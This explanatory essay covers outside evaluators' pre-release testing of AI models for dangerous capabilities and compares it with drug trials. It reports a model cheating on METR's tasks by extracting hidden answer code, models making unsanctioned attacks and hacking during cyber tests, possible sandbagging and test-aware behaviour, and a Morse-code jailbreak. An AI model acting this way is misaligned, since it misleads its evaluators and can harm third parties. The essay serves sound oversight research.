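# Staged pre-release testing of AI models' dangerous capabilities by outside evaluators

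## What outside testing before release is, and who does it

In outside testing before release, people who do not work for the company that trained a new AI model (the developer) examine the model while the developer can still withhold it or change the terms of its release. These outside evaluators may be government institutes, non-profits or firms. They look mainly for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused them or if the model used them without authorisation. Carrying out a cyberattack is the usual example, and helping someone make a biological weapon is another. There is no single agreed protocol. A small number of organisations have worked out the practice since 2023, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers.

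In one case from June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (the name suggests that OpenAI had removed the guardrails), along with the model's raw written reasoning, a set-up guide, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR never held the model itself, but worked through an API, a connection over which the evaluator sends requests and receives the model's output. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

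METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol its standard suite of software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting every cheat as a failure, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. The estimate exceeds 270 hours if cheats count as successes, and is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if they are excluded. METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities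 and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### The basic terms

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces output. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model at the cutting edge of capability. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act. This software, called scaffolding, consists of tools, a prompting procedure and some way of handling errors. For example, an agent can search a network for weak points, read the results and try something else, whereas a chatbot can only describe how to do the search.

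A run is one attempt by a model at one test task. A model may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so evaluators usually do several runs and report how many succeeded.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes methods that include rewording the prompt, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on the subject, getting past its refusals and building better scaffolding. The institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. This matters because a low score after inadequate elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

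Safeguards limit misuse, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Anthropic sells one model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An evaluator who tests only Fable measures the model's ability and its safeguards together, and cannot easily tell which of them caused a refusal or a failure.

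A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or a delay in release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models gives two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

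### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through two different kinds of test. One used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for an agent to attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through on every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

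The other test, which AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's release, concerned the model's tendencies. Evaluators asked it only to complete a cyber exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real computer. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model made a range of unsanctioned attacks, at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or a supplier that the victim trusts.) Neither test can replace the other, since a model may be able to break into a network but never do so unasked. But ability and tendency are hard to separate in practice. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, the model's tendency to cheat changed the estimate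 more than twentyfold.

To test the safeguards, the evaluator instead leaves them on and plays the attacker, trying to get harmful help from the model. Developers tend to do this once they know the model has the dangerous capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are developers, says that the developer usually first assesses whether a model crosses a threshold and, if it does, applies safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

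All of these are tests of a model. An audit can also cover the company, including its practices and how its staff work, as a guest on a Lawfare podcast explained. METR has done both at Anthropic. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access and some information from Anthropic. METR saw far more internal material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

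### The evaluators

Five bodies come up again and again.

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to a UK government factsheet, it tests leading models before and after release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and a former staff member said on Lawfare that its early mandate included "testing models pre-deployment". In 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to the British institute's summary, the model trails the leading closed American models.

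METR grew out of the work of Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022. Barnes told TIME that a neutral third party ought to be developing such tests. METR focuses on long software tasks and on whether models could speed up AI research.

Apollo Research, in London, is best known for its work on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private security company that builds and runs cyberattack tests for developers.

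The Frontier Model Forum lists three purposes for using an outside evaluator. The first is to confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, checking that they measure what they are meant to measure, or reviewing the argument from the results to the conclusion. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, working from an unredacted copy. The second, which the Forum calls robustness, is to test the developer's claims with methods the evaluator chooses. AISI's cyber ranges are an example. The third is to add capacity where the developer lacks the expertise or staff. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that a model near one may also need independent methods.

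In this list, developers treat outside testing as support for their own decisions. AISI's 2024 account overlaps with the list but adds that testing lets governments learn what is coming and prepare, a purpose the Forum leaves out. AISI also thought the science was too immature for an evaluator to certify any model as safe.

### From the 2023 summit to the agreements of May 2026

Government testing goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where a group of governments and leading developers made a non-binding agreement that governments should help test new models both before and after release. At the same time, Britain launched what is now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced a similar institute. In April 2024 the two institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, which the British institute lists among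 its early milestones.

The first tests followed within months. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before releasing it in June 2024. That August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of the year the two institutes had together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The Trump administration then dropped AI security reviews that it called overly burdensome, and in June 2025 it renamed the institute CAISI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious software vulnerabilities. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The voluntary agreements let officials from across the government test the models,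 in classified settings if necessary. Devin Lynch, formerly of the White House cyber office, objected that CAISI had named its partners without saying what it would test for. NIST later took down its press release.

Developers can still choose whether to cooperate in this way, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted in July, a month after a US executive order on the subject. Governments can also obstruct each other's testing. Citing *Politico*, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the story appeared.

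### Why before release, and why in stages

A developer can act on a bad result more easily before release, when it can still strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets access or delay the launch. After release, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it, and it cannot recall a model whose files anyone can download. Models still need testing after release. AISI points out that new tools, further training or a better agent framework can raise a model's abilities long after launch.

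Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late. It observes that outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before launch, although developers use their models internally well before that and some of the gravest risks may arise during that use. Its example is the 2026 "Hugging Face incident", one of several in which a model did unsanctioned hacking during a cyber evaluation. The incident happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. The argument is sound for harm inside the company, but it does not weaken the case for pre-release tests of what the public could do with a model.

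Testing is done in stages because some tests take far more effort than others, and nobody can run all of them on every model for every danger. A question set that is run and graded automatically takes little effort and covers many topics. Tests of agents take more work to build; many follow the "capture the flag" format, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours probing a model by hand, and usually try each scenario only once. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, needs participants, a comparison group and careful design.

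There isn't time either. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for a light automated round, including checks and reporting, another one to two weeks for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for full red teaming and uplift studies. On that schedule, METR's ten days would cover the light round and perhaps part of the next. AISI planned to deal with the limited time by running the slower tests when the quick ones gave a worrying or surprising result. A stage here is a set of tests with its own question and conditions for entering and leaving it.

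The tests also differ in how much harm they could do themselves. A question set endangers nobody, but an agent with its safety filters off and access to the open internet can do real harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in July 2026, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations, an episode it disclosed in its *Incident Report*. That is a reason to keep the riskiest set-ups for models whose earlier results call for them, but doing so depends on the early tests being good enough to detect signs of danger. AISI listed how good they are as an open question, since if a light test misses a dangerous ability, the heavier test that might have found it is not run.

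## What carries over from drug trials and what does not

Drug trials are the usual comparison for testing AI models in stages before release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an "FDA-like" regime for AI to a US congressional hearing in 2023, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) recount in *An FDA for AI?*, and Microsoft and others have proposed licences along similar lines. The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. A company must apply to it before giving a new drug to people, and the drug then usually goes through three phases of trials. FDA's *Step 3* gives their typical sizes and aims:

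| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug show signs of working, and what other side effects appear? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug benefit a specific population? | 25–30% |

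Phase 1 trials often use dose escalation, in which researchers treat consenting patients at rising doses until too many have unacceptable side effects. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes the "3+3" design as the most common method for cancer drugs. In this design, researchers treat three patients at a time and use the side effects in each group to choose the dose for the next. The highest dose with an acceptable risk is the maximum tolerated dose.

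Later trials depend on a control group and an endpoint. The control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Researchers assign patients at random so that the groups do not differ systematically, and often keep both patients and staff from knowing who received what (blinding). The endpoint is the outcome the trial measures, and changing it can change which drug looks better. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) gives the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. A stronger drug may look better if the endpoint is death, but worse if it also includes disabling strokes.

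The AI Security Institute plans to run light tests first and heavy ones later, the same order as in drug trials. A drug that does no serious harm in phase 1 goes on to larger trials, which are more likely to reveal rare side effects, but a model that shows no sign of dangerous capabilities in the light tests may not be tested further.

### An average effect and the most a model can do

A drug trial estimates the average effect of a drug in a population. If patients who take it live four months longer on average, that is useful to a doctor who treats many patients. Evaluators use a capability test to find the most a model can do when a skilled person uses it, because one capable attacker can do severe harm with the model even if most people could not.

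RAND, an American research organisation, has produced both kinds of result from the same set of cyber challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI tools including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

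Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for a total of less than $20, using prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. Both the models and the tools had changed since the trial, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But by April 2026, three months after the trial ended, AI could do more than the trial's small average effect might have suggested.

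Averages also hide rare successes. Suppose a model enables one person in fifty to do something dangerous that nobody could do without it. In a trial with 75 people in each group, one or two would be expected to succeed with the model and none without it, and the difference would almost never be statistically significant. Similarly, a model that succeeds on 1% of its runs has a poor average, but if the runs are independent, an attacker who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. That is enough if the attacker can recognise a success and loses little by failing.

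A drug trial also differs from a capability test in what it samples. Its patients come from a population that the researchers can describe, so its result applies to similar patients. A capability test samples tasks and runs. More runs give a more precise success rate for the chosen tasks, but reveal nothing about tasks that nobody thought to include, and there is no list of all possible cyberattacks to draw from at random. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example of a missed task: one system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after its release.

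### A dose with no ceiling

The closest equivalent to a drug's dose in a capability test is how much computing the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what tools it has. Evaluators often measure computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A result holds only for the dose that produced it, so the AI Security Institute reports the dose with its results. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, "given a 2.5M token limit", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

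Dose escalation ends because the body can tolerate only so much. AI testing has no comparable limit. A model's performance on a task may level off, but a better tool or another million tokens may raise it again. Evaluators stop when they run out of time or money, and an attacker may have more of both. FDA advises anyone comparing two drugs to check whether the one that seems weaker was given at too low a dose. The corresponding problem in AI testing, under-elicitation, is harder to rule out because there is no known equivalent of a maximum dose.

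### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If a model fails every run of a dangerous task, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the ability, but it may also have failed by chance. A model that succeeds on 26% of its runs will fail ten in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 runs with no successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) presents a theorem that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. For such rare harms, the paper recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The theorem assumes roughly independent trials with a fixed rate of harm, so it may not apply when an evaluator adapts each attempt to the last.

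More runs do not help if the test itself is faulty. The agent's tools may not work, the prompt may be poor, or the model may refuse the task, and every run then fails for the same reason.

Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that two treatments do not differ. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a margin set in advance. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the drugs, and the new drug passes if the interval rules out a shortfall larger than the margin. In an equivalence trial, they must also show that the new drug is not better by more than the margin. But two drugs will look alike if neither worked in the trial, perhaps because the patients did not take their pills. The researchers therefore also have to show that the trial could have detected a difference, a property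 that FDA calls assay sensitivity.

Carelessness is also more dangerous in a trial that aims to show no difference between groups. Most mistakes make the groups look more alike, so a company that hopes to show its drug beats a placebo has more reason to avoid them than a company that hopes to find no difference. A developer that wants to release a model also has less reason to avoid mistakes, because weak elicitation makes the model look safer.

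The closest parallel is a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. Equal rates in the drug and placebo groups are not enough, because the trial may have been unable to detect the side effect. According to FDA, such a trial should ordinarily include a positive control, a third group who take a drug that does cause the side effect. If the side effect appears in that group but not among those taking the new drug, the result is evidence that the new drug does not cause it.

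Let *s* be the chance that a test would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had it, and assume that a model without the ability never passes. If the model fails the test, the odds that it has the ability are multiplied by 1 − *s*. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability to about 9% if *s* = 0.9, but only to about 41% if *s* = 0.3. The evaluator cannot tell from the failures alone how large *s* is, but can get some idea from a positive control.

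For a capability test, the control can be a model known to succeed at the tasks, run with the same tools, budget and scoring. If it fails, the evaluator should repair the test before drawing any conclusion about the new model. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the AI Security Institute's simulated network, the reason might have been that the network had no way in, since nobody had planted one. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, succeeded, which showed that a way in existed.

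A second control is an easier task of the same kind that the new model should be able to do. Evaluators need it because the new model may require different prompts from the old one, or may underperform on purpose, and a control that uses another model would not reveal either problem. The control also has to be near the threshold, since a test that detects an expert hacker may miss a competent one. For an ability that no model has yet shown, an evaluator can at least have a human expert complete the task in the same environment. Positive controls are established guidance for drug trials, while for AI they are a proposal based on the same reasoning, although evaluators get part of the benefit whenever they run old and new models on the same tasks.

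Even a well-controlled test does not establish an upper limit on what a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a conservative safety margin above them.

### Where the trial method fits: uplift studies

An uplift study does have people to randomise, a control group and an endpoint, so it can borrow the methods of drug trials almost unchanged. Here "uplift" means the difference that access to a model makes, but the word has caused some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, while the AI Security Institute uses it for the help a model might give to bad actors.

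*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial took place after the models were released, but a pre-release trial could use the same design. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

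The main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial did not show that AI gave no help. It could not even rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, because the interval was not entirely below 2. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work proved much harder than that. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A third group with an experienced biologist to advise them would have been a positive control. If that group had mostly failed too, it would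 have meant that the tasks were probably too hard for the trial to detect any kind of help.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. People in the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices at using AI as well as at biology, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The trial also showed no simple dose-response relationship, since people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

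The trial also had two problems that are rare in drug trials. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while it was running, and the AI group received both, so the treatment changed partway through. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both problems as threats to a trial's validity and recommends fixing the model version in advance.

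Developers have begun to run such studies before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group planned a hypothetical attack with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers had defined in advance what would count as "material" uplift, and they found it only for radiological weapons. Yet some of the plans written with the model's help received ratings equal to an expert's. A developer deciding on release needs both results, because the first compares group averages and the second is closer to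 a maximum.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial that compared a pre-release version of Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3. Drug researchers would call Kimi K3 an active control. Such a comparison shows how much a new model would add to the help already available, but a trial with only those two groups cannot show that either model is harmless. That would require a group with no model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help with biological weapons, but cautioned that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. A single outlier is mostly a nuisance in a drug trial, but a participant who did unusually well with the model would deserve a closer look in a test for dangerous capabilities.

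These studies define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues allowed up to two weeks of laboratory experience. For biological weapons, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone with a completed degree in the subject, whereas Reflection recruited people from outside science and engineering. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people from outside science for written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds for computer-based work. Results from such different groups should not be averaged together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, since a lone amateur and a well-equipped organisation stand to gain different things.

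AI evaluations also use substitute endpoints. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, a constraint that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses, so they use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Drug researchers similarly measure tumour growth instead of waiting to see who dies. In both cases, the result is useful only to the extent that the substitute predicts the real outcome.

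Not everyone thinks that uplift studies should imitate drug trials. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests made no sense for such studies. It recommends describing in detail how people's behaviour changes when they have the model, partly because nobody was using the studies to make a yes-or-no decision. That reason is weaker for pre-release tests, because the developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the advice about description is sound, and the most informative part of Hong and colleagues' trial was arguably its record of how far each person got.

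### What changes after the test, and who bears the risk

A drug sold after approval contains the same molecule as the one tested in the trial, but a model can gain abilities after testing and keep the same name. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that such behaviour, rather than a real loss of ability, caused a dip in one Claude model's uplift trial results.

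The people at risk also differ. Volunteers in a drug trial have knowingly agreed to take an experimental drug, and FDA can halt a trial that exposes them to unreasonable risk. Once the drug is in use, the patient who suffers a side effect is also the one who hopes to benefit. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack has agreed to nothing and may never have used the model. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, makes the same point about AI more generally, that the people who use a system are often not the people it affects most. A developer therefore cannot weigh benefit against harm for one informed person, as a doctor can.

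### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for an approval regime

The FDA's power rests on what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may release it. Drugs largely meet the conditions that such a system depends on, but Carpenter and Ezell judged in 2024 that AI might not yet meet them.

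One condition is a product that the regulator can identify, which AI in 2026 meets only in part. In medicine, the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Leading AI developers give their models names and version numbers, but Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, and either could do more inside an agent than as a chatbot. An approval would have to cover a particular combination of model, safeguards and tools, and would in effect lapse whenever a customer changed one of them.

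The risks also have to be measurable, and AI is further from meeting this condition than any of the others. Researchers know how to detect liver damage from a drug and estimate its frequency, and they know what it does to the patient. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable indicators for catastrophic harm from AI, and thought this was perhaps the most important obstacle. Some of the harms have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compared expert red teaming with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Evaluators can now measure some abilities well, as in the AI Security Institute's simulated network, but they cannot do so for others, as METR found when cheating disrupted its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a precise measure of a model's ability does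 not give the probability that someone will use that ability to do harm.

Testing has to be observable. The FDA knows which drugs are in trials and sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. Its view is still incomplete, because five years after it approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Outside evaluators of AI generally see what the developer agrees to show them, as in METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government's agreements of May 2026 are also voluntary.

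The last condition is that development should be hard to hide. A company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, since doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it, and a drug that fails usually goes unused. An unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it or if its developer uses it internally. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that the owners of large data centres might be able to detect the training of a new model, and that oversight would be easier if only a few companies could afford such training. The leading developers are few and well known, but it is harder to see what they do with a model before outsiders test it, which is when the "Hugging Face incident" happened.

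Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with no power to block a new drug. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved and particular crises forced changes. They add that AI may not allow the same gradual approach, because the worst harms could occur while regulators are still learning and could be hard to recover from.

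## Choosing the evaluator and agreeing the terms

An AI developer usually chooses its outside evaluators and negotiates what they may see and publish, whereas a drug company cannot choose which regulator judges its drug. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers typically give access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts let a developer influence when the work happens, what it covers and what is published.

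### What each kind of evaluator brings

| Kind | Main strengths | Who pays | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as AISI or CAISI | Classified knowledge, official standing | Taxpayers | Government and developer, by agreement |
| Non-profit, such as METR or Transluce | Developing and publishing methods | Largely donors; some also accept fees or computing credits from developers | The developer |
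| Firm, such as Irregular or Goodfire | Specialist skill, extra capacity | Customers, including developers, and investors | The developer |

Staff at a government institute can compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The institute also has the standing of a state body, though in Britain and the United States it still needs developers to agree to the tests. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits its work with the British and American institutes for concrete improvements to its systems. The drawback is that politics can interfere with testing. For example, the White House reportedly tried to delay the British institute's access to new models.

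Non-profits have more freedom to publish. METR, for example, released its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol together with its reasons for distrusting them. But a non-profit that takes no money from developers still has donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that funding and staff tie many of these organisations to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. The two ties could bias reports in opposite directions, since a donor with shares in an AI company gains from a mild report, while a donor who fears catastrophe may expect an alarming one.

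Firms can offer skills that are scarce elsewhere. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its work for OpenAI is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it.

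Specialist tests can also be expensive. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have had to buy information about them for $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Why evaluators depend on developers' goodwill

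The main conflict of interest is that evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer can decline to work again with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Chan blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited API access. Some testers said they now had days instead of weeks, and evaluators often had to share a single connection with a cap on requests.

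Chan described a pressure, not a particular act of retaliation. An evaluator under that pressure could, without falsifying anything, leave out a test likely to cause trouble or word a doubtful result gently, and readers of its report would have no way of knowing.

Leading AI developers promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026, after news of the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's models. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they committed to "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Outside evaluators who work inside a company in this way are called embedded evaluators. Apollo welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

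In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners but had not kept its chief executive's promise, which seems fair. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

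### What to settle in writing

The developer can decide later what public promises like these mean, so an evaluator needs the details in a contract. Embedded work goes beyond testing one model before release, but the developer and evaluator still have to settle many of the same terms. OpenAI and its evaluators have published some of their terms.

**Scope and changes to the plan.** Under OpenAI's plan, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within one large training run and the access agreed for it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to refuse only with good cause.

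Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. An evaluator who sees an unexpected sign of danger needs to be able to investigate it. But if either side could quietly drop a test after seeing early results, unfavorable findings might go unreported. One workable rule would let the evaluator add tests within agreed limits and require the final report to list any planned test that was dropped and who dropped it.

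The contract should identify the exact model version under test, including its safeguards and tools. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds, and expire when those conditions are no longer met.

The model version tested also affects what the evaluator can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, one of which makes any work with a version that hasn't been publicly released confidential. If an evaluator tests an early version and OpenAI releases a later one, the results for the early version stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

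**Publication and redaction.** The same contract required OpenAI's written approval before any publication and made its terms confidential. The 2026 pilots are more open. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

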